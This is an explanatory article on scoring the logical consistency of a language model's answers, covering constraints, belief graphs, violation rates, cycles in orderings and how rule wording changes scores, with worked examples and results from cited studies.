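# Scoring the consistency of a language model over a whole set of answers

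## Answers, constraints and belief graphs

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions in ordinary language. Its answers to a set of related questions may each look plausible but be impossible together. A consistency score measures how far a set of answers is from being jointly possible. Researchers count the logical rules that the answers break, or look for answers that run in a circle (A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A). They also test whether all the answers could be true at once and, if not, work out how many would have to change.

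A model that says carbon dioxide increases the population of polar bears should not also say that carbon dioxide decreases it. Song, Son and Lee (2025) give this example in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, related questions of this kind one at a time, and only 51.1% of the resulting sets of answers were consistent.

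### Statements, answers and confidences

An experimenter starts with a list of statements, which are sentences that can be true or false, such as "a whale is a mammal". They turn each statement into a yes/no question and record the model's reply as "true" or "false", usually with a confidence between 0 and 1. They can take this confidence from the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" or "no". The confidence applies to the recorded answer, not to the statement, so "false, 0.60" means that the model answered "false" with a confidence of 0.60.

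Much of the literature calls the recorded answer a belief. In a footnote to *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) count a "yes" to "Is X true?" as enough for a model to believe X. They add that a definition could require more, such as the model also answering "yes" to paraphrases of X and to statements that follow from X.

Whether a language model has beliefs in a fuller sense is a separate question. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) defends the word "belief" with an argument that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made about raccoons. Dennett argued that we may as well call the animal's state a belief, because the reasoning that predicts its behaviour is the same whatever we call the state. The paper found only limited belief-like qualities in the models it tested, which had about 100 million parameters (the adjustable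 numbers inside a network) and were tiny by later standards. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that the description generally fits better as capability increases. Smolin and Wilder study a hidden quantity that they infer from behaviour, whereas a consistency score is calculated from the recorded answers alone.

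### Constraints

A constraint is a logical rule that links the truth of statements. The most common kind is the implication, such as "if a whale is a mammal, it is an animal", written *mammal → animal*. The part before the arrow is the condition, and the part after it is the conclusion. A model breaks an implication only when it answers "true" for the condition and "false" for the conclusion. A model that denies that a whale is a mammal therefore cannot break *mammal → animal*, whatever it answers about whether a whale is an animal. A condition may have several parts. In an example from Kassner and colleagues, "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal" together imply that giraffes give live birth.

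"If a whale is a mammal, it is an animal" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if a whale is not an animal, it is not a mammal", because the same combination of answers breaks both. But a model's percentage scores on an implication and its contrapositive can be very different. Hase and colleagues tested pairs such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain". When their model correctly accepted the fact, it also got the consequence right 85.6% of the time. When it got the consequence wrong, it rejected the fact only 16.5% of the time. The same failure, accepting the fact while missing its consequence, lowers both scores. The scores differ because they divide the number of these failures by different totals, and the model accepted facts often but missed consequences rarely.

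Mutual exclusion is the rule that two statements cannot both be true. For example, nothing is both a mammal and a fish. This can be written as *mammal → not fish* or *fish → not mammal*, which are contrapositives and so logically equivalent. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early system for repairing a model's answers, includes both, so a score that counts rules will count the same constraint twice.

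An either-or constraint requires at least one of several statements to be true. A stricter form adds mutual exclusion, so exactly one must be true. It applies to a statement and its negation, such as "the sky is blue" and "the sky is not blue."

All of these rules fit one common form, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold:

| Constraint | As a list of alternatives |
|---|---|
| A → B | not A, or B |
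| A and B exclude each other | not A, or not B |
| at least one of A and B | A, or B |

Logicians call such a list a clause. Clauses are useful because the programs that search for consistent sets of answers take them as input.

Constraints can also be hard, allowing no exceptions, or soft, carrying a penalty that counts against any set of answers that breaks them. "If X is a dog, X has a tail" suits a soft constraint because some dogs have lost their tails, and *BeliefBank* uses it as an example with a penalty of 0.8. Whoever builds the graph chooses which kind to use, and one question may need both. For a multiple-choice question, *Language Models with Rationality* has a hard constraint that at least one option is true and a soft one that no more than one is, because some questions have several defensible answers.

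In a belief graph, the nodes are the statements, each with the model's answer and confidence, and the links are the constraints between them. In Kassner and colleagues' formal version, each rule also has its own node, joined to every statement it mentions, so a rule can involve three or more statements. They draw arrows to make the rules readable, but influence runs both ways along a link, so a conclusion that looks false is evidence against the condition.

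A set of answers is satisfiable if all of them can be true together under the hard constraints. If the model has answered every statement in the graph, this is easy to check by going through the constraints one at a time and seeing whether the answers break any. It is harder to check when some statements have no answer, because we then have to determine whether the missing answers can be filled in without breaking a constraint.

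### Why checking pairs is not enough

A tempting shortcut is to compare the answers two at a time and to pass the set if no two of them contradict each other. Song and colleagues show with three sentences why this fails:

- The train arrives at 8 or at 9.
- It does not arrive at 8.
- It does not arrive at 9.

Going through the possible arrival times settles the matter.

| Arrival | "8 or 9" | "not at 8" | "not at 9" |
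|---|---|---|---|
| at 8 | true | false | true |
| at 9 | true | true | false |
| at another time, or never | false | true | true |

Any two of the sentences are both true in some row of the table, but no row makes all three true. A set of sentences that is contradictory as a whole, but becomes consistent when any one sentence is removed, is called a minimal conflict, or in logic a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Minimal conflicts can be of any size. For example, if the first sentence allowed a third possible hour and a fourth sentence ruled that hour out, any three of the sentences would be compatible but all four together would not.

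In a belief graph of the same example, "the train arrives at 8" and "the train arrives at 9" would be two statements, both with the answer "false", and the first sentence would become an either-or constraint between them. Whether a sentence is treated as a statement or a constraint depends on whether one is willing to doubt it.

The shortcut also becomes more likely to reject a consistent set as the set grows. A set of N statements contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the shortcut rejects the whole set if the judge wrongly calls even one pair contradictory. Suppose the judge makes this mistake on 5% of compatible pairs, independently each time. Ten consistent statements make 45 pairs, so the shortcut will wrongly reject the set about nine times in ten.

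Measurements show both weaknesses. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify sets as consistent or inconsistent, either by judging every pair or by reading the whole set at once. They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which is 1 when every verdict is right. Calling every set inconsistent would score 0.416.

| Test sets | Pair by pair | Whole set at once |
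|---|---|---|
| Set-LConVQA (questions and answers) | 0.566 | 0.926 |
| Set-SNLI (sentences joined by logical rules) | 0.493 | 0.710 |

Every inconsistent set in Set-LConVQA contains two answers that directly contradict each other, so a perfect judge of pairs would make no mistakes on this dataset. GPT-4o still did badly when judging pair by pair, probably because it found contradictions in consistent sets. The researchers note that the pairwise method tends to label sets inconsistent. Some contradictions in Set-SNLI appear only when three or more sentences are taken together, as in the train example, so even a perfect judge of pairs would miss them.

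### A worked example: the whale

A small invented example brings these parts together. A model has answered six questions about whales.

| Statement | Short name | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whale is a mammal | mammal | true | 0.95 |
| A whale is a fish | fish | true | 0.60 |
| A whale has gills | gills | true | 0.55 |
| A whale has lungs | lungs | true | 0.90 |
| A whale is an animal | animal | true | 0.95 |
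| A whale breathes air | breathes air | false | 0.60 |

Nine rules link the statements:

1. mammal → animal
2. fish → animal
3. mammal → not fish
4. fish → not mammal
5. fish → gills
6. mammal → lungs
7. gills → not lungs
8. lungs → not gills
9. lungs → breathes air

Rules 3 and 4 state one mutual exclusion in both directions, and rules 7 and 8 state another. The example treats all nine rules as exact. In reality, lungfish have both gills and lungs, which breaks the exclusion between the two, but whales do not break it.

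Answers like these are plausible. The model in *BeliefBank*'s opening example answers "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills. The whale model's mistakes also look like those of a system that has learned two conflicting descriptions of whales, one from zoology and one from what sea animals generally look like, without settling on either. Its zoological answers, about mammals and lungs, have high confidence, and its answers that treat whales as fish have low confidence.

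The nine rules are correct, and a zoologist's answers about the whale satisfy all of them, with "true" for *mammal*, *lungs*, *animal* and *breathes air* and "false" for *fish* and *gills*. Someone who thinks the whale is a fish would answer "true" for *fish*, *gills* and *animal* and "false" for the rest. Those answers also satisfy all nine rules, though only one of the six is right. A consistency score can therefore show that something in a set of answers must be false, but not that any particular answer is true.

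### Graphs whose links record edits

The term "belief graph" has a second meaning. In the graphs described so far, a link stands for a logical rule, but in those of Hase and colleagues it shows that changing a model's answer to one statement also changed its answer to another. They took a model trained to label statements true or false and adjusted its weights until it reversed its answer to one statement, *u*. They then drew an arrow from *u* to each other statement *v* whose answer had also changed. Repeating this for each of *n* statements can yield up to *n*² − *n* arrows.

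The researchers built one graph from 10,444 claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and another from 8,642 statements in LeapOfThought, a dataset of facts and their consequences. The graphs had 1.88 million and 9.71 million arrows, about 1.7% and 13% of the possible number. In the samples they examined, the researchers could see no reason why some statements were connected and others were not, and they describe the pattern as essentially random. On FEVER, 5% of the edits each turned at least 211 correct answers into wrong ones.

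They also tested whether the arrows chain together, meaning that if editing A changes B and editing B changes C, then editing A also changes C. This held 66.64% of the time on FEVER and 24.38% of the time on a sample from LeapOfThought. They would expect 100% from a logically consistent model.

Counting violations makes sense only on a graph of rules. A rule such as *mammal → animal* holds whatever the model answers, so the answers can violate it. In a graph of edits, an arrow only records how one network responded to one method of editing, so there is nothing for the answers to violate. A graph of edits can instead be used to check whether the dependencies inside a network resemble logical ones. In the small models of 2021 they mostly did not, but this may not be true of much larger models.

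### Older roots

Keeping a collection of claims in order is a much older problem than language models. In the 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a truth maintenance system, a program that stored the reasons for holding each item in a database and dropped an item when no good reason for it remained. The system only kept items in line with their recorded reasons. A separate procedure dealt with contradictions, and only with those that the surrounding program had flagged. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) corrects the many later descriptions that credit such systems with keeping beliefs consistent. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a later system that recorded "nogoods", close precursors of the minimal conflict. A nogood is a set of assumptions that has led to a contradiction, and the program recorded it so that it would never again try a combination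 containing that set.

Philosophers have approached the problem by studying how beliefs should be revised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the dominant theory to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM model its name. In that model, a reasoner who accepts a new claim gives up old ones only when forced to, and then as few as possible. This principle often leaves a choice open. For example, someone who believes two unrelated things and learns that they are not both true can satisfy it by giving up either one. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment" and giving up the least entrenched first. Confidences often play the same role for a model's answers. The theory idealises by assuming that a set of beliefs already contains everything that follows from it, while a model's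 recorded answers cover only the questions somebody thought to ask.

The most similar work is on knowledge graphs, large databases of facts that programs extract from web pages. In 2013, *Knowledge Graph Identification*, by Pujara, Miao and colleagues, presented a method for working with the output of NELL, a program that had labelled Kyrgyzstan both a country and a bird, although the database's own rules made those labels mutually exclusive. NELL had also assigned high confidence to the claim that the "Kyrgyz Republic" had a capital, Bishkek, and under the rules only countries have capitals. Once the method had recognised the two names as one place, the capital counted as evidence for "country". The method weighed all such facts, confidences and rules together, and on the NELL data it produced a graph of 4.9 million facts in 130 minutes. On a music database to which the researchers had deliberately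 added errors, it raised F1, which combines the share of accepted facts that are true with the share of true facts that are accepted, from 0.634 to 0.823. *BeliefBank* cites this work as a close analogy to its own task, in which a language model replaces the web extractor as the source of noisy claims.

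## Counting broken constraints

The most direct way to score a set of answers is to count the rules it breaks. *BeliefBank* does this, and so do later studies that use its data.

### The violation rate

A rule is applicable if the model accepts its condition. The violation rate, τ (the Greek letter tau), is the share of applicable rules that the model breaks:

τ = broken rules ÷ applicable rules

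Consistency is then 1 − τ.

The whale model answered "true" for *mammal*, *fish*, *gills* and *lungs*. These four statements supply the conditions of all nine rules, so every rule is applicable. The model breaks rules 3 and 4 (nothing is both a mammal and a fish), rules 7 and 8 (nothing has both gills and lungs) and rule 9 (whatever has lungs breathes air). That makes τ = 5/9, or 0.56, and consistency 0.44. A model that answered by tossing a coin would accept about half the conditions and break about half of the rules that applied, so its consistency would be around 0.5, slightly better than the whale model's.

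The measure comes from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which defines two rates over collections of related examples, such as three sentences that a model compares with one another. The global violation rate, ρ (rho), is the share of all collections in which the model breaks at least one rule. The conditional violation rate, τ (tau), is the same share taken only over collections in which at least one rule's condition holds. A collection with five broken rules counts the same as a collection with one. If the six whale answers formed a single collection, this τ would be 1 and consistency would be 0. Kassner and colleagues cite Li's measure in *BeliefBank* but count rules instead of collections, which gives the whale 0.44.

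Li and colleagues also showed that ordinary error is a special case of inconsistency. They treated a labelled example as an unconditional rule that the model should give that label. If a dataset contains only such rules, both ρ and τ equal the share of examples that the model gets wrong.

### Why only applicable rules count

An implication holds trivially when its condition is false. If the denominator included those cases, a model could improve its score just by accepting fewer conditions. Something like this happened in Li and colleagues' experiment.

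They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral to it. It was right about 90% of the time on a standard test. They then gave it 100,000 sets of three image captions, labelled P, H and Z, and checked its judgements against five rules. One rule was symmetry: if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. The other four linked all three sentences. For example, if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is travelling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third.

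Next they trained the model further, with a penalty for inconsistent judgements. Its accuracy on the standard test stayed at about 90%, and the violation rates fell.

| Rule | ρ before | ρ after | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 18.1% | 1.1% | 59.6% | 25.5% |
| All four three-sentence rules | 4.5% | 0.6% | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| Only "entails, then contradicts" | 1.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% | 46.5% |

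On the last rule, ρ fell by almost nine-tenths while τ hardly moved. Dividing ρ by τ gives the share of triples that met the rule's condition, which dropped from about 3.6% to about 0.4%. The retrained model labelled far more pairs neutral (84% of the P–H pairs, up from 60%), so its answers seldom met the condition, but when they did, they still broke the rule nearly half the time. The extra neutral labels may well have been correct, because the researchers had picked the captions at random from a common topic. But the model had not learned to follow this rule, which is clear from τ but not from ρ.

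Li and colleagues warn that, without any labelled examples, the same training can push every judgement to "neutral". The model's answers then never meet the condition of any constraint, so they break no constraints and τ is 0/0.

### How the wording of the rules changes the score

The whale example lists each of its two exclusions twice. Without the duplicates, the model breaks three of seven rules, so consistency rises from 0.44 to 0.57 even though the model's answers are the same.

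Writing an exclusion in both directions also biases the score downwards, because a broken exclusion counts twice and a kept one only once. A model that accepts both *mammal* and *fish* breaks rules 3 and 4. A model that accepts only *mammal* keeps rule 3, and rule 4 does not apply to it.

Rewriting rules as their contrapositives has an even larger effect. The whale model answers that a whale is an animal, so if rule 1 is written as *not animal → not mammal*, it does not apply and drops out of the count. The same happens to rules 2, 5 and 6, which the model also satisfies. A broken rule never drops out this way, because its contrapositive is broken too.

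| How the rules are written | Broken | Applicable | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine as first listed | 5 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Each exclusion counted once | 3 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Rules 1, 2, 5 and 6 as contrapositives | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |

All three lists are logically equivalent. Adding rules that follow from the ones already listed would change the score again. A consistency score of 0.44 therefore means little without the list of rules used to compute it.

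### What a single wrong answer costs

Suppose a zoologist answers the six whale questions correctly but makes one slip. The score depends heavily on which answer is wrong.

| The one wrong answer | Broken | Applicable | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fish*: true | 3 | 8 | 0.63 |
| *gills*: true | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| *lungs*: false | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| *animal*: false | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| *breathes air*: false | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
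| *mammal*: false | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |

*Fish* is a hub, a statement that appears in many rules, and wrongly accepting it breaks three of them. In a larger graph, a hub might have fifty consequences, so one mistake could break fifty rules. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (2019) studies a closely related problem and shows that a measure that counts minimal conflicts lacks "bounded continuity", roughly a guarantee that no single change can move the score out of proportion. A measure based on the smallest repair has this property.

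*Mammal* is also a hub, but wrongly denying it breaks no rules, because the three rules that start from *mammal* stop applying and the remaining answers satisfy the others. A wrong "true" is much more likely to raise the violation rate than a wrong "false".

The extreme case is a model that denies everything. Every condition in the whale example is positive, so if the model answers "false" six times, no rule applies and none is broken. The model's τ is then 0/0, but a program that gives a perfect score whenever no rule is broken would score it 1.

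Something close to this has happened in practice. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained Macaw-large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on statements of which about 90% were false. The model learned to call nearly everything false. Its F1 on new animals and plants fell from 0.81 to 0.03, while its consistency fell only from 0.83 to 0.72. Consistency stayed below 1 because the model still accepted a few statements but rejected some of their consequences. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) reports an F1 of 0.14 and a consistency of 0.79 on the seven entities that supplied the training data.

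The rate also doesn't reflect how serious a conflict is. A model that calls a poodle a dog but denies that it has a tail breaks one rule. Calling a poodle both a dog and a plant is a much stranger mistake, but it also breaks one rule, or two if the list states the exclusion in both directions. Neither mistake would visibly change a score based on thousands of rules.

### Remedies and their costs

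Asking about each statement and its negation can catch a model that denies everything, since exactly one of the two should be true. A model that rejects both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" has broken this rule, which, unlike an implication, can't be satisfied by denying a condition. Calanzone and colleagues used this test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. After training on implications alone, the model had a consistency of 0.99 on implications and 0.01 on negations. Training on both kinds of rule raised the negation score to 0.82 but lowered the implication score to 0.76 and F1 from 0.98 to 0.75.

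The negation test doubles the number of questions and also tests whether the model handles the word "not" correctly. The model that scored 0.01 had an F1 of 0.98 on the positive statements, so its errors probably came from misreading the negated sentences rather than from errors about the facts.

Kassner and colleagues tried backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or …", which list every animal in the data that has the property. A model breaks such a rule only if it accepts the property and denies every animal on the list. A model that denies everything therefore breaks none of these rules, although Kassner and colleagues say that the rules discourage this trivial solution.

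Backward rules can also mislead. In *BeliefBank*, a program changes a language model's answers to reduce the total penalty for broken rules. The model had correctly said that a rat is not a cat. But rats have tails and catch mice, and under several weak rules, such properties were evidence that an animal is a cat. Together, these rules outweighed a strong rule to the contrary, so the program changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

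To avoid treating all conflicts alike, one can give each rule a weight and divide the total weight of the broken rules by the total weight of the applicable ones. If the two gills-and-lungs rules counted half, because of lungfish, the whale's τ would be 4/8 and its consistency 0.50. However, the score then partly reflects the choice of weights. Kassner and colleagues used one weight for backward rules and another for all other rules, and picked the pair that gave the repaired answers the highest F1 on 1,072 labelled statements. Those weights reflect how useful each kind of rule is for correcting answers, which is different from how bad it is to break one. The consistency score in *BeliefBank* doesn't use them and counts every applicable rule equally.

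A more recent remedy corrects for rules that are easy to satisfy by chance. Of the four ways to answer two statements, three satisfy an implication, but only two satisfy "exactly one is true". Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, work with probabilities instead of yes/no answers. They calculate the probability *P* that a model satisfies a rule and compare it with the probability *P*₀ that random answers would:

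corrected score = (*P* − *P*₀) ÷ (1 − *P*₀)

A corrected score of 0 means the constraint is no more likely to be satisfied than by chance, and 1 means it is certain to be satisfied. If *P* is 0.8, the corrected score is 0.2 for an implication, where *P*₀ is 0.75, and 0.6 for "exactly one is true", where *P*₀ is 0.5.

Richardson and colleagues tested twelve models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They looked at which next words were plausible under each model and reported how often the model beat chance. On statements paired with their negations, the models beat chance in only 16% to 23% of cases. On implications, larger models did worse. Google's Gemma 3 fell from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion. The larger versions tended to give a specific fact, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", a higher probability than its broader consequence, "a golden retriever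 is a mammal". The researchers caution that this does not mean the larger models reason worse overall.

The correction does not solve the problem of denial. If a model assigns probability *p* to the condition and *q* to the conclusion, and the two are treated as independent, it breaks the implication with probability *p*(1 − *q*). This is below the chance level of 0.25 whenever *p* is below 0.25, whatever *q* is, so a model that gives every condition a probability below 0.25 beats chance on every implication.

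### Perfect consistency

Research on questions about images often uses a stricter score. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConVQA, a dataset in which each group of questions concerns one fact about a picture. For a large building, the questions might be "What size is the building?" and "Is the building small?". "Perfect consistency" is the percentage of groups in which the model answers every question correctly.

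Every group that passes is consistent, because correct answers can always be true together, but a consistent group can still fail. In one of Ray and colleagues' examples, a model is given a picture of a small child and answers that the child's size is "large", that the child is not small and that the child is large. These answers are consistent but all wrong, so the group fails. Someone who consistently takes the whale for a fish would also fail, despite breaking none of the nine rules.

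The score also rises and falls with accuracy. ConVQA's automatically generated part has about 3.4 questions per group. The first model that Ray and colleagues tested answered 70.3% of them correctly. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got about 30% of the groups entirely right (0.703 to the power 3.4), and it actually got 36.3%. After training on similar questions, its accuracy was 83.2%. Random mistakes would then give about 53% of groups entirely right, and it got 54.7%. Higher accuracy alone can account for nearly all of the apparent gain in consistency.

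In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) also use the score and acknowledge that it excludes wrong answers that agree with each other. They defend it as a proxy by arguing that any wrong answer in a ConVQA group implies an inconsistency. That is true when the model gets other questions in the group right, but the example of the child shows that it can be false when every answer is wrong.

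### Two scores for one model

Scores may not be comparable even when studies use the violation rate on the same data. Three groups have measured the unmodified Macaw-large on *BeliefBank*'s statements about animals and plants. Mitchell and colleagues did so while testing ConCoRD, a system in which a second model estimates the constraints.

| Study | Statements | Rules | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
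| Kassner and colleagues, 2021 | 12,525 | 2,612 | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Mitchell and colleagues, 2022 | 12,636 | 4,060 | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Calanzone and colleagues, 2025 | 12,636 | 2,224 | 81% | 83% |

None of the three groups explains the gap between the first row and the others. F1 compares answers with the correct labels and does not involve the rules, so a different list of rules cannot have raised it by 14 points, and the 111 extra statements are too few to have done so. Unless somebody revised the labels, Macaw-large must have given different answers.

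The wording of the questions is the most likely reason. Mitchell and colleagues asked questions such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?" and offered the options "Yes." and "No.". The examples in *BeliefBank* also call for a yes or no but are shorter, such as "Do swallows have gills?". Calanzone and colleagues, who warn that answers can depend heavily on the format of the question, used the 2022 format and ConCoRD's evaluation functions, and got results close to the 2022 ones. Most of the model's errors in 2021 came from accepting false statements. A format that led to fewer of these errors would raise F1, and probably consistency as well, because fewer pairs of accepted statements would exclude each other.

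The way exclusions were counted may also have contributed. The 2,612 rules of 2021 consist of 1,836 implications and 388 exclusions, with each exclusion written twice. The 2,224 rules of 2025 equal 1,836 plus 388, which suggests that each exclusion now appears once. The 4,060 rules of 2022 would fit 1,836 implications in both directions plus 388 exclusions. If a model accepted every statement and each listed rule counted once, dropping the duplicates would raise its consistency from 70.3% to 82.6%. Macaw-large rejected many statements, so the effect on its score is unknown. The formula printed in the 2022 paper covers only implications with a positive conclusion, so it doesn't show how the program scored exclusions.

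The 11-point gap is larger than the 8.5 points that ConCoRD's repair added to Macaw-large's consistency, so comparing scores across these papers can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, the model that Calanzone and colleagues trained into denying nearly everything scored 0.72, which would make it as consistent as the unmodified Macaw-large of 2021.

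## Chains, cycles and transitive closure

Adding rules that follow from those already on the list changes the whale model's score, just as rewording the rules did. For example, if mammals have lungs, and anything with lungs breathes air, then mammals breathe air. The transitive closure of a list of rules is the list plus every rule that can be derived by chaining rules together in this way.

### Derived rules

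Chaining the nine whale rules forwards, from condition to conclusion, gives three new ones.

| Derived rule | Chain |
|---|---|
| mammal → breathes air | mammal → lungs → breathes air |
| mammal → not gills | mammal → lungs → not gills |
| fish → not lungs | fish → gills → not lungs |

The model accepts the conditions of all three new rules and rejects their conclusions, so it breaks all three. Violations rise from 5 of 9 rules to 8 of 12, even though the answers are the same and the new rules follow from the old ones.

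Removing redundant rules can also shorten the list. Rule 8 is the contrapositive of rule 7. Rules 3 and 4 say that nothing is both a mammal and a fish, which follows from the other rules because mammals have lungs, things with lungs have no gills, and fish have gills. The remaining six rules imply all nine, and the model breaks only two of the six.

| List of rules | Broken | Applicable | Consistency |
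|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules that imply the rest | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| The original nine | 5 | 9 | 0.44 |
| The nine and the three derived rules | 8 | 12 | 0.33 |

When a model has answered every statement, a derived rule cannot expose a conflict that the original list misses. Suppose A implies B, B implies C, and the model accepts A but rejects C. If it accepts B, it breaks the second rule, and if it rejects B, it breaks the first. Derived rules become useful when the model was not asked about B. If the whale model had answered only *mammal*, *animal* and *breathes air*, the only listed rule connecting them would be *mammal → animal*. The model keeps that rule, so its consistency would be 1. Adding the derived rule *mammal → breathes air* would expose the conflict.

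Taking the transitive closure of the list does not always lower the score. An example is the chain *poodle → dog → mammal → vertebrate → animal*, with two models that each make one mistake about a poodle.

| The one wrong answer | Consistency, four listed rules | Consistency, with derived rules |
|---|---|---|
| *animal*: false | 0.75 (1 of 4 broken) | 0.60 (4 of 10 broken) |
| *dog*: false | 0.67 (1 of 3 broken) | 0.86 (1 of 7 broken) |

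The model that denies *animal* scores better than the one that denies *dog* on the short list but worse on the closed list, because every other term in the chain implies *animal* but only *poodle* implies *dog*. Even when two models get the same questions and are scored on the same rules, adding the derived rules can change which one scores better. A study that reports a violation rate should therefore say whether its list is closed.

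### Orderings and cycles

Comparisons such as "earlier than" are transitive, so if A is earlier than B and B is earlier than C, then A is earlier than C. We can draw each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. The transitive closure adds an arrow wherever a path of arrows leads from one item to another. If the arrows form a cycle, following it from A back to A implies that A is earlier than itself, which is impossible.

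Transitive closure shows that a contradiction exists but not how big it is. In a cycle of twenty items, it places every item before every other, though a single wrong answer may have created the cycle.

If a model has compared every pair once, any cycle of more than three items contains three items that form a cycle themselves. Suppose the answers run A → B → C → D → A. If the arrow between A and C points to C, then A → C → D → A is a cycle, and if it points to A, then A → B → C → A is one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to three items. If some comparisons are missing, a cycle of four can exist without a cycle of three.

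Counting cycles can exaggerate how inconsistent a model's answers are. Suppose a model orders A, B, C and D perfectly except that it puts D before A. This creates two cycles of three items and one of four, but removing the arrow from D to A breaks all of them. The smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle is called the minimum feedback arc set. We can also find it by placing the items in the order that leaves the fewest arrows pointing backwards, since those backward arrows form the set.

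### Why the minimum is hard to find

Richard Karp showed in 1972 that this problem is as hard as many famous puzzles. One is to find the fewest junctions at which to post guards so that every road in a network has a guard on at least one end.

We can turn the guard puzzle into a question about cycles. We split each junction into an entrance and an exit, with an inner arrow from the entrance to the exit. For each road, we draw an arrow from the exit of each junction to the entrance of the other. Every road then creates a cycle through the inner arrows of its two junctions. Removing a junction's inner arrow breaks every cycle that passes through the junction, just as a guard there covers every road that meets it. Removing a road arrow is never better than removing the inner arrow of the junction it enters, because every cycle that uses the road arrow also uses that inner arrow. The smallest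 number of arrows we must remove to break every cycle therefore equals the smallest number of guards needed to cover every road.

Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A program can find the best order for a small set of items without trying every possible order. It finds the best order for each small group of items and uses the results for larger groups. Twenty items have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders but only about a million groups, which an ordinary computer handles easily.

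For larger sets, programs approximate the minimum number of arrows that must be removed to leave no cycle. Removing the backward arrows in any order of the items leaves no cycle, so their number is an upper bound on the minimum. Reversing an order swaps its backward and forward arrows, so one of the two orders has at most half of all the arrows pointing backward, and the minimum is never more than half.

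### Dates, maps and family trees

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, built a score on this idea and applied it to twelve models. They call a set of relations composition-consistent if it respects all the relations that follow from combining others, such as "the father of a father is a grandfather". They look for the composition-consistent set that contains the facts stated in the prompt and disagrees with as few of the model's answers as possible. The inconsistency score is the number of disagreements divided by the number of questions.

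The tasks covered three subjects:

- **Time.** Models compared the release dates of 20 works of art, or the birth dates of 20 ancient or 20 recent figures. The "ancient" set includes medieval writers such as Hugh Primas.
- **Space.** Models gave the direction between US cities, US states or points on an invented map. An answer such as "northeast" supplies two arrows, one for east–west and one for north–south.
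- **Kinship.** The prompt gave ten relations among eleven people in a four-generation family, and models had to work out the others.

Each question named two items in a set order, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. Twenty items therefore gave 380 answers about 190 pairs. Where the prompt supplied no facts, the paper divides the backward arrows by the number of pairs, not the number of answers, so that the worst possible score is 100%. A selection of the results, in per cent:

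| Model | Recent figures | Ancient figures | States, east–west | States, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.05 | 9.50 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.07 | 13.68 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 3.68 | 14.74 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.03 | 25.93 | 88.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.96 | 57.14 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 64.36 | 83.73 | 89.7 | 68.5 |

DeepSeek-R1's 1.05% on recent figures corresponds to two backward arrows among 380 answers. Most models did worse on ancient figures, perhaps because their confidence in the dates was lower. Lin and colleagues read through inconsistent answers and found that a model sometimes gave different dates for the same event on different occasions. In other cases, a model worked out the dates correctly but in the opposite order from the question, then did not reverse its conclusion to match.

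They also found that some models said "before" more often than "after", which can greatly increase the score. A model that always says "before", whichever item the question names first, would give every pair one arrow in each direction. Any order then leaves one backward arrow per pair, so the model scores 100%. It contradicts itself on all 190 pairs, but each contradiction involves only two items, and a single bias explains all of them. A high score may therefore be weak evidence about whether a model can order a long chain of items consistently.

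A model that answers by coin toss gives opposite arrows for about half of the pairs, so on average no order can bring its score below 50%. How far the score exceeds 50% depends on how good an order the search finds. Lin and colleagues' program ranks items by the number of arrows pointing at them, which would give such a model a score of about 82% with 20 items and 89% with 51, the number of "states" in the data. DeepSeek-V2-16B's scores on ancient figures and on east–west directions are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce, but a partial bias towards one answer could also explain them.

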